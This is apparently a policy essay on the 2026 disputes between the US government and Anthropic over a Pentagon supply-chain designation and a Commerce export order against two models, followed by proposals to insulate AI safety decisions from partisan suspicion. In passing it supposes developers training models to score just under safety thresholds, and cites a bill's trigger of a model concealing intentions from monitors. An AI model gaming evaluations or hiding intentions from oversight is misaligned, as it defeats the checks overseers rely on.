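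The wording of the statutes explains some of the disagreement. The statute Lin considered covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The statute before the appeals court covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas and Rao decided that someone can manipulate a system without bad intent, so the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objected that a supplier could now become a security risk by openly enforcing its own contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson raised a similar objection in dissent, writing that Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She did not decide the question of retaliation.

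The First Amendment was the same in both courts, so statutory wording can't explain why Lin and the majority disagreed about retaliation. Amodei's February 26 statement was both a refusal to sign and a public criticism. To tell which one Hegseth was punishing, a judge would need to know how he treated a company that refused without criticising him publicly, or one that criticised him publicly and then signed. The January essay is the closest example of criticism without a final refusal. The Pentagon kept negotiating after it, which supports the majority, as does Hegseth's wanting the same clause in every AI contract.

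The scale of the response supports Lin's view. A buyer who can't get the terms it wants normally buys from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. A failed negotiation doesn't explain why the federal housing finance agency had to give up Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army couldn't use it to answer customers' emails. Katsas and Rao reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, so they didn't have to account for the wider bans. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than similar AI models, so Claude's opacity alone is no reason to exclude one supplier. Retaliation seems the likelier explanation for the wider bans, though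 the contract dispute may be enough to explain the Pentagon exclusion.

A suspicious reader of either ruling will notice who appointed the judges. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. Katsas was also a deputy White House counsel in Trump's first term. But a Republican president appointed Henderson too, according to *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech*, so her dissent should carry some weight with Republicans.

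Anthropic also had some unexpected supporters. The court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* include briefs on its side from the libertarian Cato Institute and from employees of OpenAI and Google. Those two companies compete with Anthropic and stood to gain from its exclusion, so lost business can't explain their employees' support. But the employees were writing for themselves, not their employers, and may have feared that the government would target their companies next.

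On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had let the Pentagon act without any prior process and despite plain evidence of retaliation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Even a victory may come too late to recover the Pentagon's business. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that about 90% of its classified AI work had already moved off Anthropic.

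### The letter of June 12

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It was an is-informed letter, a non-public notice that immediately imposes an export licence requirement on a single company. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Officials had often used such letters to stop particular chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

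Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company switched both models off for everyone that night because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what went wrong. According to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who gave the government's account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a serious way past the safeguards on Fable, the version for the general public. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. If so, Amazon had a financial reason to keep quiet, which makes its warning more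 credible.

Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow gap, which exposed a few minor weaknesses. It said the government had known about these weaknesses before Fable's release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted by Willison (2026), the letter contained no specific details of the danger. Outsiders could not judge between these accounts without seeing the tests.

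In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he acted because he feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This is compatible with what Sacks said, because good safeguards should stop a hostile army, among other users. But restricting access by nationality is a poor remedy for a flaw in a model's safeguards. An American criminal could exploit the flaw as easily as a foreign one, and the order shut out some of the researchers Anthropic might have needed to fix it. Officials may have chosen a rule about foreigners only because export law was the fastest tool they had.

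The department acted without an interagency review. A review would have taken time, but it could have tested the evidence and given outsiders some assurance that more than one department found it convincing.

### Whether using a model is an export

Most of the legal doubts about the order concern the meaning of "export". A company that gives a foreigner a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, has fairly clearly exported something. But people who use Fable over the internet receive only answers to their questions, not the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and that it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill extending export controls to remote access.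 Rozenshtein observed that the bill would hardly have been necessary if the department already had that power.

The department could answer that a rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train a copy on the replies, which is called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds the argument weak because engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the rules on releases to foreigners exclude finished software.

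Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, but his order cut off access for every foreign national, including civilians in countries such as Canada. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put model weights on the department's control list, but Trump's officials had abandoned it a year earlier. Rozenshtein had filed a brief for Anthropic in the Pentagon case, but he still thought the order had a plausible legal basis, unlike the supply-chain designation.

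The first known lawsuit over the order came from a user, a company called Legion Legaltech, which sued the government on June 23. It argued, among other things, that Fable and its answers count as informational materials, which sanctions law protects. The department withdrew the letter a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

### How the order ended

Senior Anthropic engineers met Commerce officials on the Monday after the letter. By June 26, Lutnick cited "significant progress". He allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he did not mention easing the restriction on Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*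 quotes his June 30 withdrawal of the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access from July 1.

DW reported that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

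This outcome fits the safety explanation fairly well. Sacks had described a flaw in the public model, and officials first restored access to the other model, for American cybersecurity firms they could vet. The reported terms all concern security, and none required Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's clause or stop criticising the administration. Officials who wanted only to hurt the company could have kept Fable off the market for much longer.

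The commitment about future models is easier to distrust because it goes well beyond the weakness officials said they were worried about. A company that cannot sell its best product is in a poor position to refuse. Officials can also reimpose the controls if "circumstances" change, a condition so vague that Anthropic must keep guessing what would trigger it.

### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

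Earlier in June, Trump had signed an executive order creating a framework under which companies can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Participation is officially voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Critics, including the progressive Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, have nonetheless called the result licensing in practice.

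Their argument depends on what happens to a company that declines a government review. Suppose a developer expects to earn $50 million a week from a new model, and the review would delay its release by two days, costing about $14 million. The developer thinks refusing would raise its chance of being banned by an is-informed letter from 2% to 20%, and that a ban would last about two and a half weeks, as Anthropic's did. A ban would cost $125 million, so refusing adds $22.5 million to the developer's expected losses. That is more than the delay would cost, so the developer accepts the review even though no law requires it. Officials don't need to threaten the developer, because it has seen what happened to Anthropic.

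Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this kind of concern among developers and their customers. Unlike a typical licensing authority, officials cannot refuse permission under the June order, and the only is-informed letter they are known to have used to block access to a model lasted 18 days. But a proper licensing law also gives companies published criteria and the right to challenge a refusal in court. The June framework puts some of the same pressure on companies without these protections, which is a good reason to think it less legitimate than licensing.

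The government has also kept the framework largely secret. In early November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Some secrecy is sensible, since a description of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same. But that doesn't justify withholding the list of models covered or the name of the official who decides. A developer asked to delay a release can't tell whether its competitors received the same request, so it can't check whether officials are treating it fairly.

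*Just Security* suggested that the Commerce Department could end speculation about its motives by publishing guidance on the threat, what a company must do about it, and whether other models were likely to face the same restriction. It added that the administration might have no alternative to private, one-off orders while it opposed broader safety rules.

### OpenAI and the charge of singling out

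Later in June, officials also got OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6, which is the best evidence that they were not simply pursuing Anthropic. OpenAI had much warmer relations with the administration, and its president had given millions of dollars to a committee supporting Trump, so a wish to punish a critic would not explain the restriction.

OpenAI received gentler treatment. It got a request before its launch and kept some of its customers, whereas Anthropic got an order after its launch and lost all users of the two models. This may be because OpenAI agreed to what officials asked, while Anthropic, by the officials' account, had refused. The treatment of GPT-5.5 is harder to explain. Anthropic said that this older model could find the same weaknesses as Fable, yet it stayed on sale, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other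 models with comparable abilities. A claim of selective enforcement requires a comparable offender, and GPT-5.5 is the closest example here, but the tests that would show whether it was comparable are unpublished.

The earlier feud is the main evidence on the other side. By June the president had called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and a judge had blocked his ban on the company. Hegseth celebrated the export order online as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But he had not issued the order, so his reaction is weak evidence of Lutnick's reasons. Several agencies were also working with Anthropic on Mythos that spring, so the administration was not uniformly hostile.

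Suppose an outsider who knew about the feud thought there was a 75% chance that hostility was behind the export order. Suppose the outsider also thought that sincere officials would have had a 60% chance of asking OpenAI for similar restraint, and vindictive officials a 30% chance. News of the GPT-5.6 request should then lower the outsider's suspicion from 75% to 60%. The request is evidence of good faith, but not enough to convince someone who began with a strong suspicion that officials were sincere. It would be even weaker evidence if they had approached OpenAI partly to answer complaints about singling out Anthropic, because vindictive officials would have had that reason too.

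Officials may have sincerely believed that the danger was real and also, after a spring of lawsuits and insults, had less patience with Anthropic than they would have had with another company. This would fit nearly everything on the public record, including the quick settlement.

### Customers abroad and Chinese models

Foreign users lost the models without warning and had no say. Constantin writes that developers in India lost access overnight, which added to a debate there about building Indian models. European developers, including Mistral in France, drew similar conclusions about depending on American suppliers. For a foreign government, the motive behind the order was perhaps secondary, because a sincere order would have cut off its hospitals and software companies just as suddenly.

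Some critics claimed that the order drove users to Chinese models. But in the week before the order, Chinese models already led on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, so the order did not create that lead. Lower prices and downloadable weights had presumably already attracted many users. To show that the order mattered, a researcher would need to find growth beyond the earlier trend. For example, if the Chinese share had been rising by three percentage points a month and then rose by four, the order could explain at most the extra point.

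Users who lost Fable 5 on Friday night also had easier substitutes, such as an older Claude model or GPT-5.5, and many European firms stayed with American suppliers. OpenRouter usage is a poor guide to what such firms do, because most OpenRouter customers are developers who can switch models by changing a line of code, while a bank or hospital often buys from one supplier under a long contract.

Even so, market shares might understate the damage. A large company can't rebuild its products around another model in eighteen days, but it can decide in that time that it needs a backup. It might keep sending 95% of its work to an American supplier while testing a Chinese or European model on the rest, and market shares would barely change until the next ban. The most useful data would show which models customers of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 before June 12 used during the ban and for several months after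 it. Without such data, the claim that the order drove large numbers of users to Chinese models has little support.

### Compliance, exit and legitimacy

Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, although it disputed the danger, had good reason to suspect the motive, and might have won in court. The compliance inequality predicts this for a rule that officials can easily check. Anyone could have seen whether Fable was still online, and breaking export law can lead to prison. The company also cut off Americans, which the order did not require, because it had no reliable way to identify foreigners.

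Anthropic may also have chosen between suing and negotiating based more on speed than on trust. It sued ten days after Hegseth announced the Pentagon's measures, and Lin temporarily blocked them 17 days later. Negotiation ended the export order in 18 days. The Commerce Department wanted changes that Anthropic could make without giving up its principles, while the Pentagon wanted it to drop the two restrictions it cared about most.

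Anthropic volunteered information to the government despite the distrust between them, at least in the spring. According to Lin, the company briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before making it available outside the company in April, weeks after the president had banned its products. It then gave government partners access and offered free help. This counts against the fear that a company will stop cooperating with a regulator as soon as it suspects political motives. But Anthropic was trying to win back a government that could do it great harm, and some of the officials it dealt with had not attacked it.

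The evidence that distrust of a rule drives customers away is weaker. Most of the customers who left Anthropic in either dispute had other reasons. In the spring they feared what the government might do to the company's partners, and in June they had lost access to the product. A restriction that left customers a choice, such as a licence that approved users could apply for, would provide better evidence. If customers who thought the restriction was political applied less often than customers with similar needs who trusted it, distrust would be the likely reason.

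Anthropic's view of the government's authority seems to have changed less than its relations with the people in charge. Days before the June letter, Amodei wrote that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, subject to outside assessment and "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic had argued for regulation for years, so most other developers would probably be quicker to conclude from one bad experience that nobody should have such powers.

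The duties Anthropic accepted on June 30 are a harder test of its cooperation than the ban was, because officials are unlikely to notice if the company sees a suspicious pattern of use, decides it is ambiguous, and doesn't report it.

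## Ways to protect safety decisions from partisan suspicion

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it didn't have to test rival models, set an end date or show its evidence to a judge. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, objected that officials had improvised with powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind" and called for legislation, without taking a side on whether the order was wise. Congress could borrow from institutions that already make sensitive decisions under political pressure. Most are designed to counter one particular suspicion, so even a design that works well may do nothing about others.

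### Commissions with members from both parties

A commission spreads a decision among several people and usually limits how many can belong to one party. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) typically has five members, three from the president's party and two from the other, according to BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. Until 2026 the law let presidents remove commissioners only for reasons such as misconduct or neglect of duty.

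A commission with members from both parties addresses the suspicion that one party controls the decision. Members from the other party see the evidence and can publish a dissent if they find it weak. If two Democrats joined three Republicans in restricting a company that had criticised a Republican president, outsiders would have good reason to believe the danger was real, because the Democrats would have no obvious wish to punish the company.

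The evidence for balancing commissions by party is indirect. The legal scholars Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel found in 2018 that recent presidents have mostly filled the other party's seats with people who actually hold different views. In the seven-country COVID-19 experiment, plans from a coalition of both sides divided people less than plans from one side. Neither finding shows that companies obey a balanced commission more readily.

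In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democrats on the FTC. Two months later the commission, now entirely Republican, demanded documents from Media Matters. Even without the votes to block the demand, two Democrats could have told the public what they thought of the majority's reasons.

One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and lost in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that limits on removing FTC commissioners are unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. That power includes issuing binding rules, deciding cases inside an agency and suing on the government's behalf. The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the president can probably now dismiss members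 of dozens of similar commissions at will, and could probably do the same with members of a new AI commission that had the power to restrict models.

Congress can still set a commission's voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a supermajority or a minimum number of members present. If a five-member commission needs four votes to issue an order, and no party can hold more than three seats, at least one member of the minority party has to agree. The rule should specify four votes rather than four-fifths of the members in office, because a president could get around a fractional requirement by firing the minority members. If the rule requires four votes, the remaining members could not issue any order after such a firing.

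A supermajority rule protects a president's critics better than it protects the public. A president would need a vote from the other party to punish a company, but could spare a careless ally by leaving too many seats empty for the commission to act. The rule can also cause deadlock even if the president doesn't obstruct the commission. The Federal Election Commission has six seats, split evenly between the parties, and needs four votes to act. It has often deadlocked, and in 2025 it lost its quorum.

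### Central banks

Politicians have a reason to want low interest rates before an election, even if inflation follows. Many countries therefore let a central bank set rates without politicians' approval. In the United States, Federal Reserve governors serve 14-year terms and the Fed covers its own costs, so a president can't easily threaten the governors' jobs or the Fed's budget.

Central bank independence has the best-measured results of any design here. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries over 1955–1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and between 7% and 9% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Independence had no visible effect on growth or unemployment. Adam Posen objected that countries with a strong lobby against inflation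 might get both an independent bank and low inflation, without one causing the other. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan later combined 59 studies and still found an effect after correcting for journals' preference for striking results.

People may still suspect political influence over a central bank even when inflation is lower. Francesco Bianchi and colleagues found that investors lowered their forecasts of interest rates within minutes of Trump's tweets criticising the Federal Reserve, by about a tenth of a percentage point in total. Investors apparently thought political pressure might work on officials even though their jobs were legally safe.

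Trump later tried to remove one governor, Lisa Cook, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* recounts. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". An AI regulator founded in 2027 would struggle to claim such a tradition. It would also lack a number like the inflation rate that anyone can check every month. If no disaster follows, the public can't tell whether the regulator prevented one or exaggerated the danger.

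### Investigators who don't regulate

The Federal Aviation Administration may be partly to blame for a plane crash, since it approved the aircraft. Congress therefore gave crash investigations to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board. The board finds the cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine an airline or ground a plane. The law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide evidence from the board.

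Having separate investigators review safety decisions addresses the suspicion that officials are judging their own work. If the Commerce Department restricted a model over an alleged flaw, a board with no stake in the order could later establish whether the flaw was real. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, says that most of its recommendations have led to changes, though some companies and regulators would have made the same changes anyway.

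*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), from the Canary Institute, describes the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 and modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board published a good investigation of a breach at Microsoft, but it was created by executive order and could not compel anyone to give evidence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo while it was still investigating Chinese hacking of telephone companies. The NTSB has lasted about sixty years because Congress wrote it into law.

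A statute protects the agency better than it protects its members from removal. In May 2025, for example, Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chairman, a Democrat. After *Slaughter*, members of a body that only investigates and recommends may have a better claim to protection from removal than members of one that gives orders, but the Supreme Court has not said so. Investigations also come too late to inform urgent decisions about whether a model should stay on sale, so they would mainly affect how much people trusted the next order.

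### Who chooses and pays the testers

People who distrust the official who announced a danger can still learn from an outside test whether it is real. The hostile regulator in the earlier example restricted 18 dangerous models and 48 safe ones, so only 27% of its orders were correct. If an outside laboratory tested each restricted model and found danger in 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones, it would confirm about 16 of the 18 correct orders and about five of the 48 groundless ones. A restricted model that also failed the laboratory's test would have a 77% chance of being dangerous. If people believe that the laboratory always agrees with the regulator, their estimate stays at 27%.

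When officials choose the laboratory, critics will suspect politics, and when the company chooses it, they will suspect that the laboratory wants repeat business. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied the second problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories polluted less.

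This study is strong evidence about honesty, but it involved chimneys rather than AI and changed several things at once. Assigning testers by lot would also make it harder for officials to pick a friendly one. The drawback is that the chosen laboratory may know little about the model. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and many of their staff have worked for the companies they would be testing.

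Outside testing may achieve little if no one has the power to act on the results. Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's June proposal could not block a model, while under Anthropic's proposal the government could.

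### Rules for making the decision

Changing who makes safety decisions usually takes a new institution. Congress could more easily tell existing officials what to do before and after they restrict a model.

The simplest safeguard is to publish the threshold for restricting a model in advance. For example, officials might announce that they will restrict any model that breaks into a simulated power grid in at least three of ten attempts. A company could then test its own model before release, and outsiders could check whether officials had applied the rule differently to allies and opponents. In June the Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model released. But thresholds go out of date, and Mark and Scher (2025) warned in *Governing AI R&D* that ordinary federal rule-making may be too slow for AI.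 Developers can also train a model to score just under a threshold without making it much safer.

Even with a published threshold, officials can test only the companies they dislike. To prevent this, Congress could require officials to run the same test on comparable models, and either restrict any that fail or explain in writing why not. This would address the complaint that Anthropic lost Fable while OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5. It would also give a company claiming selective enforcement the comparable case that courts require as proof. The extra tests would take time, and officials and companies would argue about which models are comparable.

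Written reasons commit officials to an explanation before they know what a court will ask. In the Pentagon case, an internal memo that complained about Anthropic's hostility in the press became some of the company's best evidence of retaliation. Officials may learn from this to write blander memos, but a judge can still compare a bland memo with the test results, which isn't possible when the reasons were given only by phone.

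An order that expires automatically addresses the fear that officials will keep a company under threat for as long as it suits them. How much this helps depends on who can renew the order. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. Kentucky's legislature, by contrast, required its own consent for the governor's emergency orders to last beyond 30 days, and soon used that power to scrap the governor's mask rule for schools.

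Requiring both parties' consent to an extension would be stronger still, but Congress can't let a few of its own members approve or cancel orders. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A commission with a four-vote rule would avoid this problem. So would an order that lapses unless Congress passes a law to continue it, since most laws need some minority votes in the Senate. The risk is that a minority could put a dangerous model back on sale by withholding its votes.

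Fast review by a judge lets a company make its case to someone who doesn't work for the president. Judge Rita Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. But Lin and the appeals court later reached opposite conclusions from much the same evidence, so a quick ruling may not settle whether officials acted in good faith. Judges also know little about AI and tend to defer to officials on security, which is another reason to give them an outside test to rely on.

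### Checking secret evidence

Officials can't publish a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, but they can show it to someone able to judge it.

Federal judges may see classified evidence without a security clearance. Since 1978 a special court has reviewed government requests for surveillance in intelligence cases, usually hearing only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the department's requests to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The inspector general found no evidence that political bias had led officials to open the wider investigation, but many Republicans were not persuaded. A judge who hears only one side can miss what it leaves out, and secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a mistake was innocent or partisan.

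Britain tries to correct this with special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue against it on behalf of the person it concerns. After seeing the evidence, the advocates generally can't discuss the case with that person, so they may never learn of an innocent explanation. American courts sometimes require less secrecy. In 2014 an appeals court ruled that the government had to show a Chinese-owned wind-farm company the unclassified evidence against it and let the company reply, even though the president had acted on national security grounds.

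AI has an advantage here because the developer already has the dangerous product. Officials need to keep a method of bypassing a model's safeguards secret from criminals and foreign governments, but they can usually explain it to the company that has to fix it. If the evidence would reveal a spy or an intercepted message, an inspector with a security clearance could instead repeat the test and publish short answers to a few questions, such as whether the bypass worked, how much harm it made possible, and whether rival models had the same flaw. The public would have to trust the inspector, and presidents can undermine that trust, as Trump did in January 2025 by dismissing about 17 inspectors general in one night.

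### Two bills in Congress

In July 2026 members of the House introduced two bills that would let the government shut down a dangerous model. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat. The Center for American Progress called both bills early attempts. It wants any power to restrict models to be temporary and open to challenge in court. LegiScan listed the *FRONTIER Act* as still in committee in September.

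| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security secretary |
| Trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control |
| Warning to the company | Required unless the danger is too urgent | Not required |
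| Written reasons | Required, and public once an order is final | Report to Congress |
| Appeal to the department | Decision within 30 days | Decision within 5 days |
| Appeal to a court | After a final order, with a narrow exception | Within 60 days of the order |
| Expiry | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None |
| Test of comparable models | Not required | Not required |
| Consent of the other party | Not required | Not required |

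The FRONTIER Act has more safeguards, but its limits on judicial review would weaken them. An emergency begins with a provisional order, which can last up to 45 days. No court could review that order until the secretary replaced it with a final one, except on claims that the law itself, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A company that accused officials of using a valid law to punish its speech might not qualify for that exception. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended before any judge examined why officials issued it.

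In the meantime the company could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to share the evidence and justify the order. But the secretary appoints the hearing officer and makes the final decision. The promotion experiment by Ståhl and colleagues suggests that a hearing run by the accused official would probably reassure few critics.

Another provision would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent much improvisation, but it might not have prevented the June order, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified by the risk that foreign military intelligence agencies would use the models. A later official could also avoid the procedure by citing espionage instead of catastrophe.

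The bill also gives officials a reason not to publish their test methods. Before making a final finding, the department must use any applicable methods the secretary has published and attach the results, but it can skip this step if the secretary has published none.

The FRONTIER Act relies on companies to choose and pay their own auditors for outside testing. It forbids companies and auditors to own stakes in each other, and bans payments that depend on the result. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which must report an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Congress's auditors would report every year on whether these organisations were independent of the industry. The Canary Institute estimates that only about five companies would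 need to hire one, so an organisation that upset one customer could lose a fifth of its market.

The commerce secretary would appoint the official in charge, a new under secretary, without a Senate vote or a fixed term. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes this as "an at-will appointee with no budget", and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* makes a similar complaint. The person who licenses the outside verifiers would therefore be about as close to the president as the person who issues the orders.

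The AI Kill Switch Act lets a company go to court much sooner. Its trigger is also harder to abuse in one respect, because officials must identify an incident instead of predicting one. But some of the incidents are vaguely defined, such as a model concealing an "intention" from a monitoring system, and a hostile official might find an example of that in many models. An order under the act never expires, so a company would depend on officials or judges to end it. Officials also couldn't use the act to address a danger that testers find before anyone gets hurt, which was the government's stated reason for acting in June.

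### Amodei's proposals and the White House Accord

In June Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A government agency or licensed private organisations could run the tests. The government could block a model that failed, but only for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three. This limit would stop officials from blocking a model because they disliked its politics. Amodei also asked for protection against favouritism, but didn't specify its form in the list of proposals.

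In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with a five-part plan: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and government control over the pace of the most advanced development. Officials could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Evaluators inside a company could warn of danger before release and tell outsiders whether an order was justified. But the power to decide who may train a model, and when, would give a vindictive official more opportunity for abuse than the power to block finished models.

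Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The objection is that a leading company is asking for rules that it can afford and smaller rivals can't. Anthropic has already begun working with outside evaluators, so that part of the plan would cost it little. People on the left share the worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) rejected Trump's view that AI needs no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

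One reply is that the waiting period would most burden whichever company is ahead, arguably Anthropic in late 2026. Another is that the government can adopt an idea without letting whoever proposed it run it. Neither fully answers the objection, because a fixed delay for everyone could also preserve the leader's advantage. A law that exempted small developers, assigned evaluators by lot and barred companies from choosing their own would be harder to describe as regulatory capture.

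The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is much less demanding. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

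In December the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Officials are not due to issue minimum standards for internal controls until a month later, so the first auditors may start work without them. Internal teams can find problems early and stop a launch without a government order, but they work for the company. The auditors are more independent, though the companies hire them. These arrangements could help with safety but do little to reduce political suspicion, because they don't limit what officials may do to a company that leaves the accord, and the president would create the board.

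### An urgent order, step by step

Suppose a government tester finds a way to make a new model write working attacks on power-grid software. The following procedure combines several of the designs above and is faster than the FRONTIER Act's at nearly every stage.

| Time since the discovery | What happens | Can people use the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–6 | Officials compare the result with a published threshold and write down their reasons | Yes |
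| Hours 6–30 | The developer sees the evidence and can fix the flaw or dispute it | Yes |
| Hour 30 | The order takes effect for 14 days | No |
| Days 2–8 | A laboratory chosen by lot repeats the test on this model and two comparable ones | No |
| Days 9–13 | A judge reads the laboratory's report, hears both sides and decides whether to uphold the order | No |
| Day 15 | The order ends, unless the judge has upheld it and four of five commissioners vote to extend it | Depends on the vote |

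The notice period exposes the public to the danger for 30 hours longer than an immediate order would. Outside testing and judicial review don't add to this, because the model is already offline when they begin. People who oppose review because they think emergencies can't wait are therefore mostly objecting to the wrong step.

Whether officials should give a developer a day's notice before a ban depends on how dangerous the delay is. Suppose officials are right 70% of the time. When they are wrong, the developer can use the day to show it and avoid a two-week ban that would cost $100 million, so notice saves $30 million on average. When they are right, each extra day online carries some chance of an attack that does $5 billion of damage. If that chance is 0.1%, the extra day costs $3.5 million on average, and officials should give notice. If it is 1%, the extra day costs $35 million, and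 they should act first and hear the developer afterwards. The two options break even when the chance is a little under 0.9%.

Officials who want to skip the notice will be tempted to exaggerate the danger, so they should have to give the judge their estimate in writing. Notice is also a bad idea for an unreleased open-weight model, because the developer could publish the weights during those 24 hours and no later order could recall them.

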